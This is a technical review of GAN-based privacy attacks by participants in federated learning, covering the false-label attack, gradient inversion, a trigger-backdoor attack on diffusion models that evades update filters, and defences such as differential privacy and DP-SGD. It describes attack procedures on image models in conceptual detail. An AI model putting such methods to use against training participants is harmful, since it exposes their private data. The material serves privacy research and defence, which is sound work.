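# Defences against GAN-based privacy attacks by participants in collaborative deep learning

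## Collaborative deep learning and who can attack it

Collaborative deep learning lets several parties train one neural network together while each keeps its own data. The parties might be hospitals that hold too few patient records to train a good model alone, or phones whose owners would rather not upload everything they type. The parties exchange changes to the network's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts, instead of data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known form, federated learning, for data on mobile devices.

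Participants in collaborative deep learning keep their data to themselves, but the data can still leak. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) showed that one participant can use the jointly trained network to generate pictures that resemble another's private ones. Their attack relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to imitate real data by competing with another. Researchers have since proposed many defences, including noise, encryption, additional parties and ways to detect the attacker. Some of these work against a different attacker from the one Hitaj and colleagues described, so it matters who takes part in training and what each participant can see.

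### One round of training

A *participant* trains the network on its own private data. A *server* collects what the participants send, combines it and sends out the result. The network they have in common is the *shared model*, and an *update* is the change in its parameters that a participant sends after training locally. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Download. The server sends the current shared model to the participants, or to a random selection of them.
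2. Local training. Each participant runs gradient descent on its own data. It measures the model's error with a loss function, computes the gradient (for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises) and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.
3. Upload. Each participant sends its update to the server.
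4. Averaging. The server averages the updates, with more weight for participants that hold more examples, and adds the result to the shared model.

If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in total, and its local training ends at parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Sending the trained parameters or only the change in them comes to the same thing, since the server knows where everyone started.

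Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to predict how long patients stay, using a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts a stay of $w$ days for everyone. For a patient who stayed $y$ days, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. A hospital's gradient, averaged over its patients, is $w$ minus their average stay. The shared model starts at $w = 2$, and η is 0.1.

| Hospital | Patients | Average stay (days) | Gradient | Update | Weight after local training |
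|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | −2 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 100 | 1 | +1 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| C | 200 | 7 | −5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |

C holds half of the patients and A and B a quarter each, so the server computes 0.25 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.275. The next round starts from this value. After enough rounds $w$ settles at 4.75, the average over all 400 patients, although no hospital sent out a patient record.

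Real systems are larger than this and do more training between uploads. Even a fairly small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging, lets each participant take many steps before uploading. For example, a participant with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round. Taking many steps per round cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with taking one.

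Hitaj and colleagues attacked an earlier scheme, which Shokri and Shmatikov described in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015). In that scheme, participants take turns, and each uploads only a selected fraction of its gradients. Hitaj and colleagues considered federated learning equivalent for their purposes and expected the attack to work there too.

The risk also depends on who the participants are. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish *cross-silo* training, among a few organisations with a lot of data each, from *cross-device* training, among very many phones or sensors with little data each. A hospital in a cross-silo federation typically takes part in every round, while a phone may take part only once, so a curious phone owner has much less to examine.

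### How a GAN learns without seeing the data

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator, $G$, turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, for instance an image. The discriminator, $D$, takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The two play a game over one quantity, $V$:

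$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $x$ is a real example, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples, $p_z$ is the distribution of the noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many draws. The first term is high when the discriminator scores real examples near 1, and the second is high when it scores fakes near 0. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to increase $V$ and updating the generator to decrease it.

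For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an example $x$ the score $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and fake examples. At a point where real examples are three times as common as fakes, the score is 0.75. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the score is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can only guess.

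Real examples appear only in the first term of $V$, and that term does not contain $G$. When the generator's parameters $\theta_G$ change, only the second term changes, and by the chain rule its gradient for one draw of noise is

$$-\frac{1}{1-D(G(z))}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x=G(z)}\cdot\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial\theta_G}.$$

Computing this requires the noise, the fake and the discriminator's parameters, but no real examples. The generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and draws the face from a witness's answers.

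Usually the same person trains both networks and owns the data, so none of this affects privacy. In collaborative deep learning, however, every participant regularly receives a network that has learned from other people's data, and can use it as the discriminator. The shared model sorts inputs into classes and does not judge whether they are real, but its score for a class can be used for the same purpose. Regular updates to the model also help the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained for too long against an unchanging discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same sample every time.

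### What the server sees and what a participant sees

The server receives each update separately. In the hospital example, it gets +0.5 from C and knows that C started from 2 with a learning rate of 0.1. Dividing 0.5 by 0.1 and adding 2 gives 7, C's average stay. If C had only one patient, the server would have that patient's record.

Something similar can happen in a real network. A neuron in a fully connected first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products up and adds a constant, the bias. For one image $x$, the gradient for the neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, for some number $c$, so dividing the first by the second returns the image. A batch of images mixes many such terms, but any neuron that responds to only one image in the batch still reveals that image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code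 Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover the exposed images and subtract their share from the gradient, which exposes more images. With this method, a server that only observes one round's gradient recovers 94–100% of batches of up to 128 images from ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs.

That result holds for networks whose first layer is fully connected and followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Modern image networks usually begin differently. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the more general method, in which the server starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one received. They concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" for modern, performance-optimised image models, even when the update comes from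 a single image. This conclusion doesn't cover attackers who already have a good model of what the private images look like. How much a server can learn therefore depends heavily on the architecture. The early alarm was probably too general, but it had consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot where two health-care providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and the project ended without an extension.

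A participant learns less about the individual updates. Hospital A sees the shared model go from 2 to 2.275. It can subtract its own contribution, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which leaves 0.225 for B and C together. If A also knows how many patients each hospital has, it can work out that the other 300 patients stayed five days on average, but not that B's average is one day and C's is seven. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes more generally that a participant can estimate the weighted sum of everybody else's contributions by subtracting its own. With only two participants, that sum is the other party's update, and with thousands it reveals very little about any one of them.

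The GAN attack works without separating one participant's update from the others. If only one hospital has images of a certain disease, everything the shared model learns about that disease comes from that hospital, however many others take part in the averaging. A server that inverts a gradient recovers particular training examples, sometimes exactly, while the GAN produces new samples that resemble the victim's class. Whether that is a privacy breach depends on the class. Generated images of handwritten sevens harm nobody, but if all the images in a class show one person's face, the samples will look like that person.

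Yue, Jin and colleagues argue in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) that it is often unrealistic to assume a compromised server, because operators usually run servers in controlled environments, whereas a hostile participant can simply join. The argument is weaker in a cross-silo federation, where the members know one another and have signed contracts.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

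A *semi-honest* party, also called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party also deviates from the protocol. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, applies both terms to the server and to participants. A malicious server might alter the shared model before sending it out so that the next updates reveal more, and a malicious participant might send false updates.

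In the passive form of the GAN attack, the attacker is semi-honest. It downloads the shared model, trains a generator on its own computer and sends in ordinary updates, so the server receives nothing unusual. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker. Hitaj and colleagues proposed the active form, in which the attacker is malicious. It also trains on its own fake samples under a false label and uploads the result, which pushes the victim's model to reveal more. It still takes its turns and uploads the agreed number of gradients, and looks like a normal participant to everyone else. A defence that looks for suspicious uploads could detect the active attack but may find nothing to detect in the passive one.

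Parties can also pool what they know. If hospitals A and B share their contributions, they can subtract both from 0.275 and recover C's average stay of seven days exactly. Protocol designers therefore usually state how many colluding parties their scheme withstands. *FastSecAgg* (2020), for example, withstands collusion between the server and up to a fixed number of participants.

Yue and colleagues studied a participant that sends poisoned updates in order to spy on the others, trying to reconstruct their data by inverting gradients. The usual defence against sabotage, filtering out odd updates at the server, and the usual defence against snooping, adding noise on the participants' side, could both fail. In some experiments, a misapplied defence improved the attacker's reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence.

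### What a defence keeps from which party

The defences can be classified by what each one hides and from which party. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes between how the parties compute the model, which determines who sees the intermediate results, and what the computed model reveals to anyone who receives it.

If the three hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server can add them up without reading them, the server no longer learns C's average stay. Hospital A still downloads 2.275, and in a real network it still downloads a working discriminator. Withholding the shared model from the participants deprives A of its discriminator, but somebody has to hold the model, and the hospitals now have to trust whoever that is.

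Noise protects against different attackers depending on who adds it. If the server adds noise to the average before sending it out, participants see less, but the server has already seen the exact updates. If each hospital adds noise to its own update, neither the server nor the other hospitals get the exact update. This reduces accuracy, because every hospital must add enough noise to hide its contribution on its own.

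## The GAN attack by a participant

The attacker that Hitaj and colleagues describe is an ordinary participant. It knows the network's structure and the list of classes, because the participants agree on both before training starts. It does not control the server and never sees another participant's individual update. It wants to find out what the examples in one class look like, although it holds none of them. Unlike someone who obtains the finished model later, it receives updated copies of the shared model throughout training and can influence what the model learns next.

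### The false label

In its simplest form the attack involves two participants. The victim holds examples of classes $a$ and $b$. The attacker holds examples of $b$ and claims to hold a class $c$ as well, though it has no real data for it. In the illustration that Hitaj and colleagues give, $a$ is handwritten 3s and $b$ is handwritten 1s, and the attacker wants to see 3s. Both train normally until the shared model and their own local models reach a set accuracy. After that they take turns:

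1. The victim downloads the shared model, trains it on its real $a$'s and $b$'s, and uploads an update.
2. The attacker downloads the result and makes a private copy to serve as the discriminator.
3. It trains a generator against the copy, adjusting the generator so that its images score higher for class $a$.
4. It generates a batch of these images, labels them $c$ and adds them to its own data.
5. It trains its local model on its $b$'s and the mislabelled fakes, and uploads the update.

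An attacker who skips step 4 and uploads an honest update carries out only the passive attack.

A classifier trained only to separate the classes in its training data is an unreliable discriminator, because it may assign high confidence to images that look like nothing in that data. Hitaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight changes to pictures of a school bus, a temple and a dog made a network classify all three as ostriches. A generator trained only to get a high score for $a$ can likewise produce meaningless images. Giving the fakes their own class makes the shared model learn the difference between real $a$'s and the generator's current output.

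This is exactly the job of a discriminator. Suppose that the victim trains on $n_a$ real examples of $a$, with distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and the attacker on $n_c$ fakes, with distribution $p_g$. Write $q_a(x)$ and $q_c(x)$ for the probabilities that the shared model assigns to the two classes. For the best possible classifier,

$$\frac{q_a(x)}{q_a(x)+q_c(x)}=\frac{n_a\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}{n_a\,p_{\text{data}}(x)+n_c\,p_g(x)}.$$

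With equal numbers of real and fake examples, the right-hand side is the score of the ideal discriminator in an ordinary GAN. The victim unknowingly supplies the real training examples.

The false label also changes what the victim uploads. Suppose the model gives one of the victim's 3s a probability of 0.98 for $a$ and 0.02 for $b$. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the network's raw output for that class is the probability minus one. Here that is −0.02, so training on this 3 barely changes the model. Suppose the attacker then uploads an update that pushes similar-looking fakes towards $c$, and the same 3 now gets 0.60 for $a$, 0.02 for $b$ and 0.38 for $c$. The gradient becomes −0.40, twenty times as large. The victim's next round of training strengthens whatever features separate its real 3s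 from the fakes, which are the details that the generator has been getting wrong. The attacker then downloads the corrected model and uses it to train the generator.

In the digit experiments of Hitaj and colleagues, the false class needed an extra output, so the network had eleven, one for each digit and one for the fakes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, object that a participant has no power to change the architecture of the shared model. An attacker can easily avoid this problem. Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, used an attacker who has real examples of $c$ and mixes the fakes in with them, so the network keeps its normal classes.

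### Digits and faces

Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on the AT&T collection, which has 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people, ten of each.

"Deep Models Under the GAN" first compares the GAN with model inversion, an older attack on finished models, outside collaborative training. Model inversion starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step so that the model becomes more confident that it belongs to a chosen class. Given the exact gradients of a convolutional network, the common type for images, trained on all of MNIST, model inversion produced no clear digits, although it works well on simpler, fully connected networks. A GAN, run once for each of the ten classes, produced recognisable ones. The comparison was a little uneven, since the generator trained alongside the classifier while model inversion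 had only the finished model. However, a participant in collaborative training also has access to the model as it trains, so the GAN's advantage is realistic.

In the collaborative version, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9, plus the false class. When both participants uploaded and downloaded all the parameters, the generator produced images that closely resembled the victim's digits. Hitaj and colleagues also ran the attack with partial sharing and with noise. To measure the effect of the false label, they ran the attack with and without it on the victim's 0s and 3s. With the false label, the images were much clearer after 50 passes over the data per participant, and the shared model also learned faster. Wang and colleagues describe the images from the passive version as unrecognisable. The passive attack, which leaves no trace in the uploads, is clearly the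 weaker of the two.

The generator started to produce good images once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. Stopping training early would therefore not help much unless the participants accepted a poor model.

Faces were harder to reconstruct. When the victim and the attacker had 20 people each, the attacker got fairly good but noisy reconstructions. Hitaj and colleagues blame the small dataset, which kept the model's accuracy low. They then tried 41 participants. Each of the 40 honest ones held photographs of a single person, while the attacker held no data and trained only on its generator's output. It still reconstructed the face on the victim's device. This result, the most alarming in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, depends on two features of the set-up. Everything the model learned about a face came from one participant, and the participants took turns, so each upload went into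 the shared model without averaging.

### When the server averages the updates

In federated learning, by contrast, if 20 participants hold equal amounts of data, the server gives the attacker's update a weight of 5%, and the other 19 updates pull the model back towards ignoring the false label. Hitaj and colleagues expected their attack to work anyway.

Wang and colleagues tested the participant's GAN attack on the AT&T faces with 20 participants, and the generator did not converge at all. They attributed this to the averaging, which had reduced the attacker's influence to almost nothing. They also computed inception scores, which rate generated images by how confidently and how variedly a standard image classifier sorts them. Real photographs scored 1.55, the participant's GAN attack 1.18 and model inversion 1.01. The score is a poor guide to likeness, since one version of Wang and colleagues'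 own attack scored 1.61, higher than the real photographs. However, the failure of the participant's attack was also clear from the images. Wang and colleagues were, however, testing a rival to the attack they were proposing.

Huang and colleagues got a different result with MNIST. They ran their version, which they call the cross-client GAN attack, under Federated Averaging with up to 200 participants. The table shows how many rounds passed before the attacker's images became recognisable, depending on the share of participants the server selected in each round.

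| Share selected | 10 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | failed |
| Half | 50 | 89 | 120 | failed |
| 30% | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

In a large group, the attack does better when the server selects fewer participants. If the server picks $m$ of $K$ participants at random, the attacker takes part in a fraction $m/K$ of the rounds with a weight of $1/m$, so its average weight per round is $1/K$ whatever $m$ is. Selecting fewer participants makes the attacker's updates rarer but gives each one more weight. Among 200 participants, updates with a weight of 1/100 or 1/200 apparently had no effect, while those with a weight of 1/60 did. In a group of ten, the attacker has plenty of weight even if the server selects everyone, and missing rounds only delays the attack.

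On these numbers, a small federation of hospitals is far more exposed than a large population of phones. Changing the training algorithm makes little difference to the attack. Huang and colleagues also attacked FedProx, SCAFFOLD and MOON, three variants of federated learning designed for participants whose data differ. The structural similarity between the generated images and real ones, where 1 means identical, was 0.49 under plain Federated Averaging and between 0.41 and 0.53 under the variants. The attack also succeeded on all six network architectures they tried.

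A participant's attack is well established for digits in federations of 50 or 100, but not for faces. Huang and colleagues recovered faces from the AT&T collection, including details such as glasses, but with only two participants. Hitaj and colleagues had 41 participants, who took turns. Only one of the three groups tried averaged training on faces with more than two participants, and it failed to obtain recognisable faces with 20.

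The studies also disagree about how much the active attack disturbs training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the shared model's accuracy dropped sharply and fluctuated, which any competent operator would notice. Huang and colleagues found only a slight loss of final accuracy. The model also took longer to converge when every honest participant held a similar mix of digits, but the attack had no noticeable effect when each held only two digits. A failed attack may therefore be easier to detect than a successful one.

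### What the samples reveal, and about whom

The generator produces new images and does not retrieve the victim's files. Hitaj and colleagues stress this about their best-known example, a reconstructed face that they consider essentially indistinguishable from a photograph on the victim's phone, although it was never among the training images. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, singles out the GAN attack as the one that a participant can easily mount, but classes its output as representations, not reconstructions.

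Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, argue that such representations often do not breach privacy, because any useful model reveals something about the population behind its training data. They say that showing a violation requires at least showing that the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. A GAN sample resembles the training examples only if all members of the class resemble one another. Handwritten 9s, for example, look much alike, so a generated 9 resembles the victim's 9s no more than anyone else's. They also ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies photographs by gender. For the class "female" it produced generic female faces, which did not reveal whether a particular woman's picture had been in the training set.

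When Huang and colleagues attacked a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they could hardly infer the original images from the output, even with only two participants. Like Melis and colleagues, they explain this by the variety within each class, since two pictures of an automobile may have little in common, unlike two pictures of the digit 1, which are nearly the same. They add that faces, fingerprints and irises are similar enough within a class for the attack to work, so it threatens the kinds of data that identify people.

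Hitaj and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They list cases in which the leak may or may not matter, and these cases are a fair test of the objection.

If the victim holds ordinary medical records, the GAN will produce generic records, which Hitaj and colleagues accept may harm nobody. If all the records belong to cancer patients, the attacker will see invented patients who all have cancer, which they think could be a violation in some contexts. By the standard of Melis and colleagues, this exposes no patient, because the attacker learns what cancer records look like in general, and a model that detects cancer has to contain that information. The attack may reveal that the participant holds such records, although the agreed list of classes often reveals this already.

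The objection is weaker for pornographic images. Generated scenes may identify nobody but still reveal to the attacker what is on the victim's device. The test that Melis and colleagues propose concerns individual training examples, whereas the harm here falls on the owner of the collection. Hiding the name of the class does not prevent this. Hitaj and colleagues ran a GAN on the roughly 6,000 horse pictures in CIFAR-10 and point out that, even if the class had the meaningless label "jj3h221f", the output would show that it contained animals and not cars. Speech recordings are an intermediate case. Hitaj and colleagues expect a GAN to generate babble, which might still reveal the speaker's language or sex.

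Suppose Alice's photographs make up a whole class. Melis and colleagues concede that in face recognition the generated face will resemble any picture of the person, including the training photographs. The attacker will learn whether Alice wears glasses and what colour her hair is. Melis and colleagues take this as evidence that machine learning works as it should, and they doubt that a good classifier could or should hide what characterises a class. Hitaj and colleagues also think that a model cannot both learn a class successfully and keep it private, but conclude that people should be wary of joining collaborative training. Alice has good reason to side with Hitaj and colleagues, because she may have wanted her phone to recognise her without wanting strangers in the same training group to be able to generate images of her face.

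Melis and colleagues also object that the active attack assumes one participant owns all the data for the target class, and they knew of no real deployment where that was so. A later experiment by Huang and colleagues weakens this objection, because the attack worked when nine honest participants all held examples of the target digit and only the attacker lacked them. In that case, however, the attacker learns what the class looks like but nothing about any particular participant.

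Some researchers claim more for the attack than the experiments support. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that a GAN attacker can determine whether a specific data point was in a participant's training set, but Melis and colleagues saw no evidence that GANs used this way can distinguish a training example from other members of its class. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also write that the cross-client attack reconstructed images from medical datasets, but Huang and colleagues tested it on digits, faces and CIFAR-10.

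Wang and colleagues designed a GAN attack for a curious server, which, unlike a participant, sees every update separately. The attack's discriminator starts each round as the shared model plus the victim's own update. It predicts whether an image is real, which class it belongs to and whether it comes from the victim. To train the discriminator to recognise the victim's images, the server needs examples from each participant, so it constructs artificial images that would have produced the updates it received. The server also needs some real images, and Wang and colleagues use the test set it keeps to check the model.

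They tested this with ten participants who held overlapping classes, and gave the victim's data a distinguishing feature. On MNIST, the victim's digits were rotated, and the server's generator produced rotated digits. On the AT&T faces, the victim's photographs showed two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of the same two people without glasses. The generator produced images of the two people with glasses. This meets Melis and colleagues' criterion, because the server learned something that was true of the victim's data and not of the class. In a stronger version of the attack, the server sends the victim a separate model that nobody else trains.

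### Newer generators

Since 2017, researchers have replaced the original GAN with better ones. In *Inference attacks based on GAN in federated learning*, Ha and Dang (2022) had an honest-but-curious participant run the attack with three types of GAN: a conditional GAN, whose generator takes the desired class as an input, a control GAN and a Wasserstein GAN. They tested these on CIFAR-10 and on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of well-known people. The Wasserstein GAN was the most stable. Its discriminator estimates how far the fakes are from the real data as a whole, rather than only sorting images into real and fake, so the generator still gets useful guidance when its images are obviously wrong. This helps an attacker, who has no real examples of the target class to check whether training has gone wrong.

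Nine years after the original attack, researchers still test new defences against it, and the false label is also still in use. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version in which each participant holds only some of the digits, and the attacker uses a conditional GAN to generate the missing ones and gives them wrong labels. Others use the passive form. In *LaDP-FL*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) give their attacker a discriminator with exactly the shared model's architecture and assume that the server is fully trustworthy.

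A different approach uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. A diffusion model trained on many public photographs learns in detail what photographs look like. In *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (2024), a single honest-but-curious participant compares consecutive versions of the shared model, extracts what it can about the others' images from the differences and sharpens the result with a diffusion model, all without uploading anything unusual. This attack tries to recover the private images themselves, whereas the GAN attack generates new examples of a class. Part of the sharpness comes from what the diffusion model learned from other photographs, so a convincing detail in the result may not have been in the private one.

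The participant sees the others' updates only after the server has combined them, so it has less information about each one. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) also uses denoising models to improve gradient inversion, but it starts from individual participants' updates, which normally only the server receives. Better image models thus help both kinds of attacker, though the server still has more informative data to start from.

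The shared model can itself be a diffusion model, in which case an attacker needs no generator of its own. *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, 2024) showed that an attacker can train hidden triggers into such a model during federated learning. Each combination of triggers makes the model output particular private images, so the attacker gets more than typical members of a class. Unlike a passive GAN attacker, this attacker has to upload altered updates. Defences that discard updates too far from the rest caught the basic version of the attack, and the paper then introduced another version that adjusts the size of its updates to get past them.

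## Record-level noise and partial sharing of updates

The scheme that Hitaj and colleagues attacked already had two defences. Participants uploaded only a fraction of their gradients and could add noise to what they uploaded. Shokri and Shmatikov designed both defences for semi-honest participants, such as medical institutions. They gave Hitaj and colleagues their source code, so the GAN attack ran against their original implementation.

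### Sharing a tenth of the parameters

In this scheme, a participant makes one pass over its own data and calculates how much each parameter has changed. It uploads a fraction of these changes, either the largest ones or a random selection of those above a threshold, and the server adds them to the shared parameters. The participant can also download only the parameters that the group has updated most.

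Most parameters change very little in any one pass, so leaving them out has little effect on accuracy. Shokri and Shmatikov report 99.14% accuracy on MNIST digits when participants share 10% of their parameters and 98.71% when they share 1%. Pooling all the data gives 99.17%, while a participant who trains alone on 600 digits gets 93.16%.

The same result explains why partial sharing does little against a GAN. The attacker needs a model that recognises the victim's class, no matter how many numbers each participant uploaded. Hitaj and colleagues tested this without noise in their two-party digit experiment. The attack still worked when they cut uploads to 10% and left downloads complete, and when they cut both to 10%. On the AT&T faces, low upload rates made the attacker's images noisier, but they also made the model much less accurate.

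### The definition of differential privacy

Adding noise is a more serious defence, because differential privacy makes it possible to state exactly what the noise hides. An old survey technique for estimating how many people have done something illegal shows the idea. Each respondent tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who has broken the law says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone who hasn't says it with probability ¼, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person broke the law. The researcher can still estimate the true share $p$, because the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + $p$/2. If 40% answer "yes", the estimate is 30%.

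Differential privacy generalises this. Take a randomised procedure $M$, such as a training algorithm with added noise, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

In the survey the two probabilities are ¾ and ¼. Their ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. The smaller ε is, the less one record can affect the output. At ε = 0.1, one record can change a probability by about 10%, and at ε = 10 by a factor of 22,000. The term δ allows for rare outcomes where the ratio exceeds e^ε, and it should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

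Two properties matter for collaborative training. When a procedure releases several outputs about the same data, their ε's add up, which is why people call ε a privacy budget. Further computation on the output alone, including training a generator on it, cannot weaken the guarantee. A GAN attack on a model with a small ε should therefore reveal almost nothing about any one record, and as far as anyone knows, no such attack has revealed more.

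### Noise on each uploaded parameter

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. Nobody knows how to calculate this for a whole pass of neural-network training, so Shokri and Shmatikov limit it by having the participant clip every change to the range from −γ to γ, with γ = 0.001 in their experiments. One record can then alter an uploaded value by at most 2γ, or 0.002. The participant adds noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with an average size equal to the sensitivity divided by the budget spent.

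The choice of parameters to upload also leaks information, since it depends on the data. The scheme handles this with the sparse vector technique, which spends 8/9 of the budget for each upload on selecting the parameter and 1/9 on releasing its value:

1. The participant adds noise to the threshold.
2. It picks a parameter at random, clips its change, adds fresh noise to the size of the change and compares the result with the noisy threshold.
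3. If the result falls short, the participant picks another parameter. Failed comparisons use up no budget.
4. If the result passes, the participant adds new noise to the change itself, clips it again and uploads it.
5. It charges the upload to the budget and starts again with a new noisy threshold, until it has uploaded the agreed number of parameters, $c$.

Because the participants add the noise themselves, the guarantee also covers a curious server.

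### How the budgets add up

Shokri and Shmatikov plot accuracy against the privacy budget *per parameter*, which makes the privacy loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a participant uploads 10,000 parameters with ε = 10 for each. That many parameters is realistic, since a 10% share of their 105,506-parameter convolutional network for digits is 10,550. All the uploads depend on the same records, so the budgets add up to 10,000 × 10 = 100,000. One record could in principle change the probability of an output by a factor of $e^{100{,}000}$. This is for one pass over the data, and fifty passes bring the total budget to five million.

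The sum is an upper limit, and the real leakage is surely far smaller, because no single image changes every parameter as much as the clipping allows. But a guarantee with ε = 100,000 rules nothing out. Hitaj and colleagues note that the scheme's ε is very large and that the effect of differential privacy at that level is questionable. Their experiments with noise are therefore a fair test of the scheme but a weak test of differential privacy in general.

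### The attack against the noise

In these experiments both participants downloaded the whole model, and Hitaj and colleagues varied the upload rate and the privacy budget per parameter. The noise sizes below follow from Shokri and Shmatikov's procedure. With a sensitivity of 0.002 and 1/9 of the budget used for the release, the average size of the noise is 9 × 0.002 divided by the budget.

| Budget per parameter | Average noise on an uploaded value | Relative to the largest allowed change (0.001) | Result |
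|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00018 | 0.18 times | Attack worked |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 1.8 times | Attack worked |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1,800 times | Attack failed; model learned nothing |

At privacy budgets of 100 and 10, the model took longer to converge, but the generator still produced good images. The attack also reconstructed one person's face in a test with 41 participants and added noise.

The attack survived noise larger than the signal because the uploads were still right more often than wrong. Consider a parameter whose true change is +0.001. At a budget of 10, after the noise and the second clipping, the upload is +0.001 half of the time and −0.001 only 16% of the time. Over many uploads the correct changes outweigh the wrong ones, so both the model and the generator learn. At a budget of 0.01, the two probabilities are 50% and 49.94%. The sign of each upload is then almost random, and neither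 the honest participants nor the attacker can learn anything.

Even that useless setting had a poor formal guarantee. Hitaj and colleagues let participants upload all 105,700 parameters with a budget of about 0.01 each, so the total budget was more than 1,000 per pass. Setting a separate budget for every parameter is an inefficient way to use noise, because the noise ruins the model long before the total becomes small.

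Hitaj and colleagues show no results between 10 and 0.01, so their experiments alone don't rule out a setting in which the model is usable and the attack fails. They argue that no useful setting of this kind exists, because the attack depends only on the model's accuracy, and the model can be accurate only if it tolerates the noise.

### DP-SGD

A more economical method was available by then. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, add noise at every step of gradient descent and limit the influence of each training example on the whole gradient, instead of on each parameter separately. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, repeats four operations:

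1. Draw a random group of about $L$ examples from the $N$ in the dataset.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each example in the group separately, and scale it down if its length exceeds a limit $C$.
3. Add up the scaled gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ$C$ to each parameter, and divide by $L$.
4. Move the model's parameters a step in the opposite direction.

In symbols, the gradient used for the step is

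$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 is scaled to a fifth of its size, so no example contributes a vector longer than 1 to the sum. The total privacy budget no longer grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The budget still grows with the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues track it with the moments accountant, which follows the distribution of the privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case at each step. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general theorem for adding up budgets. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure and the model's parameters and controls all the training data except the record in question.

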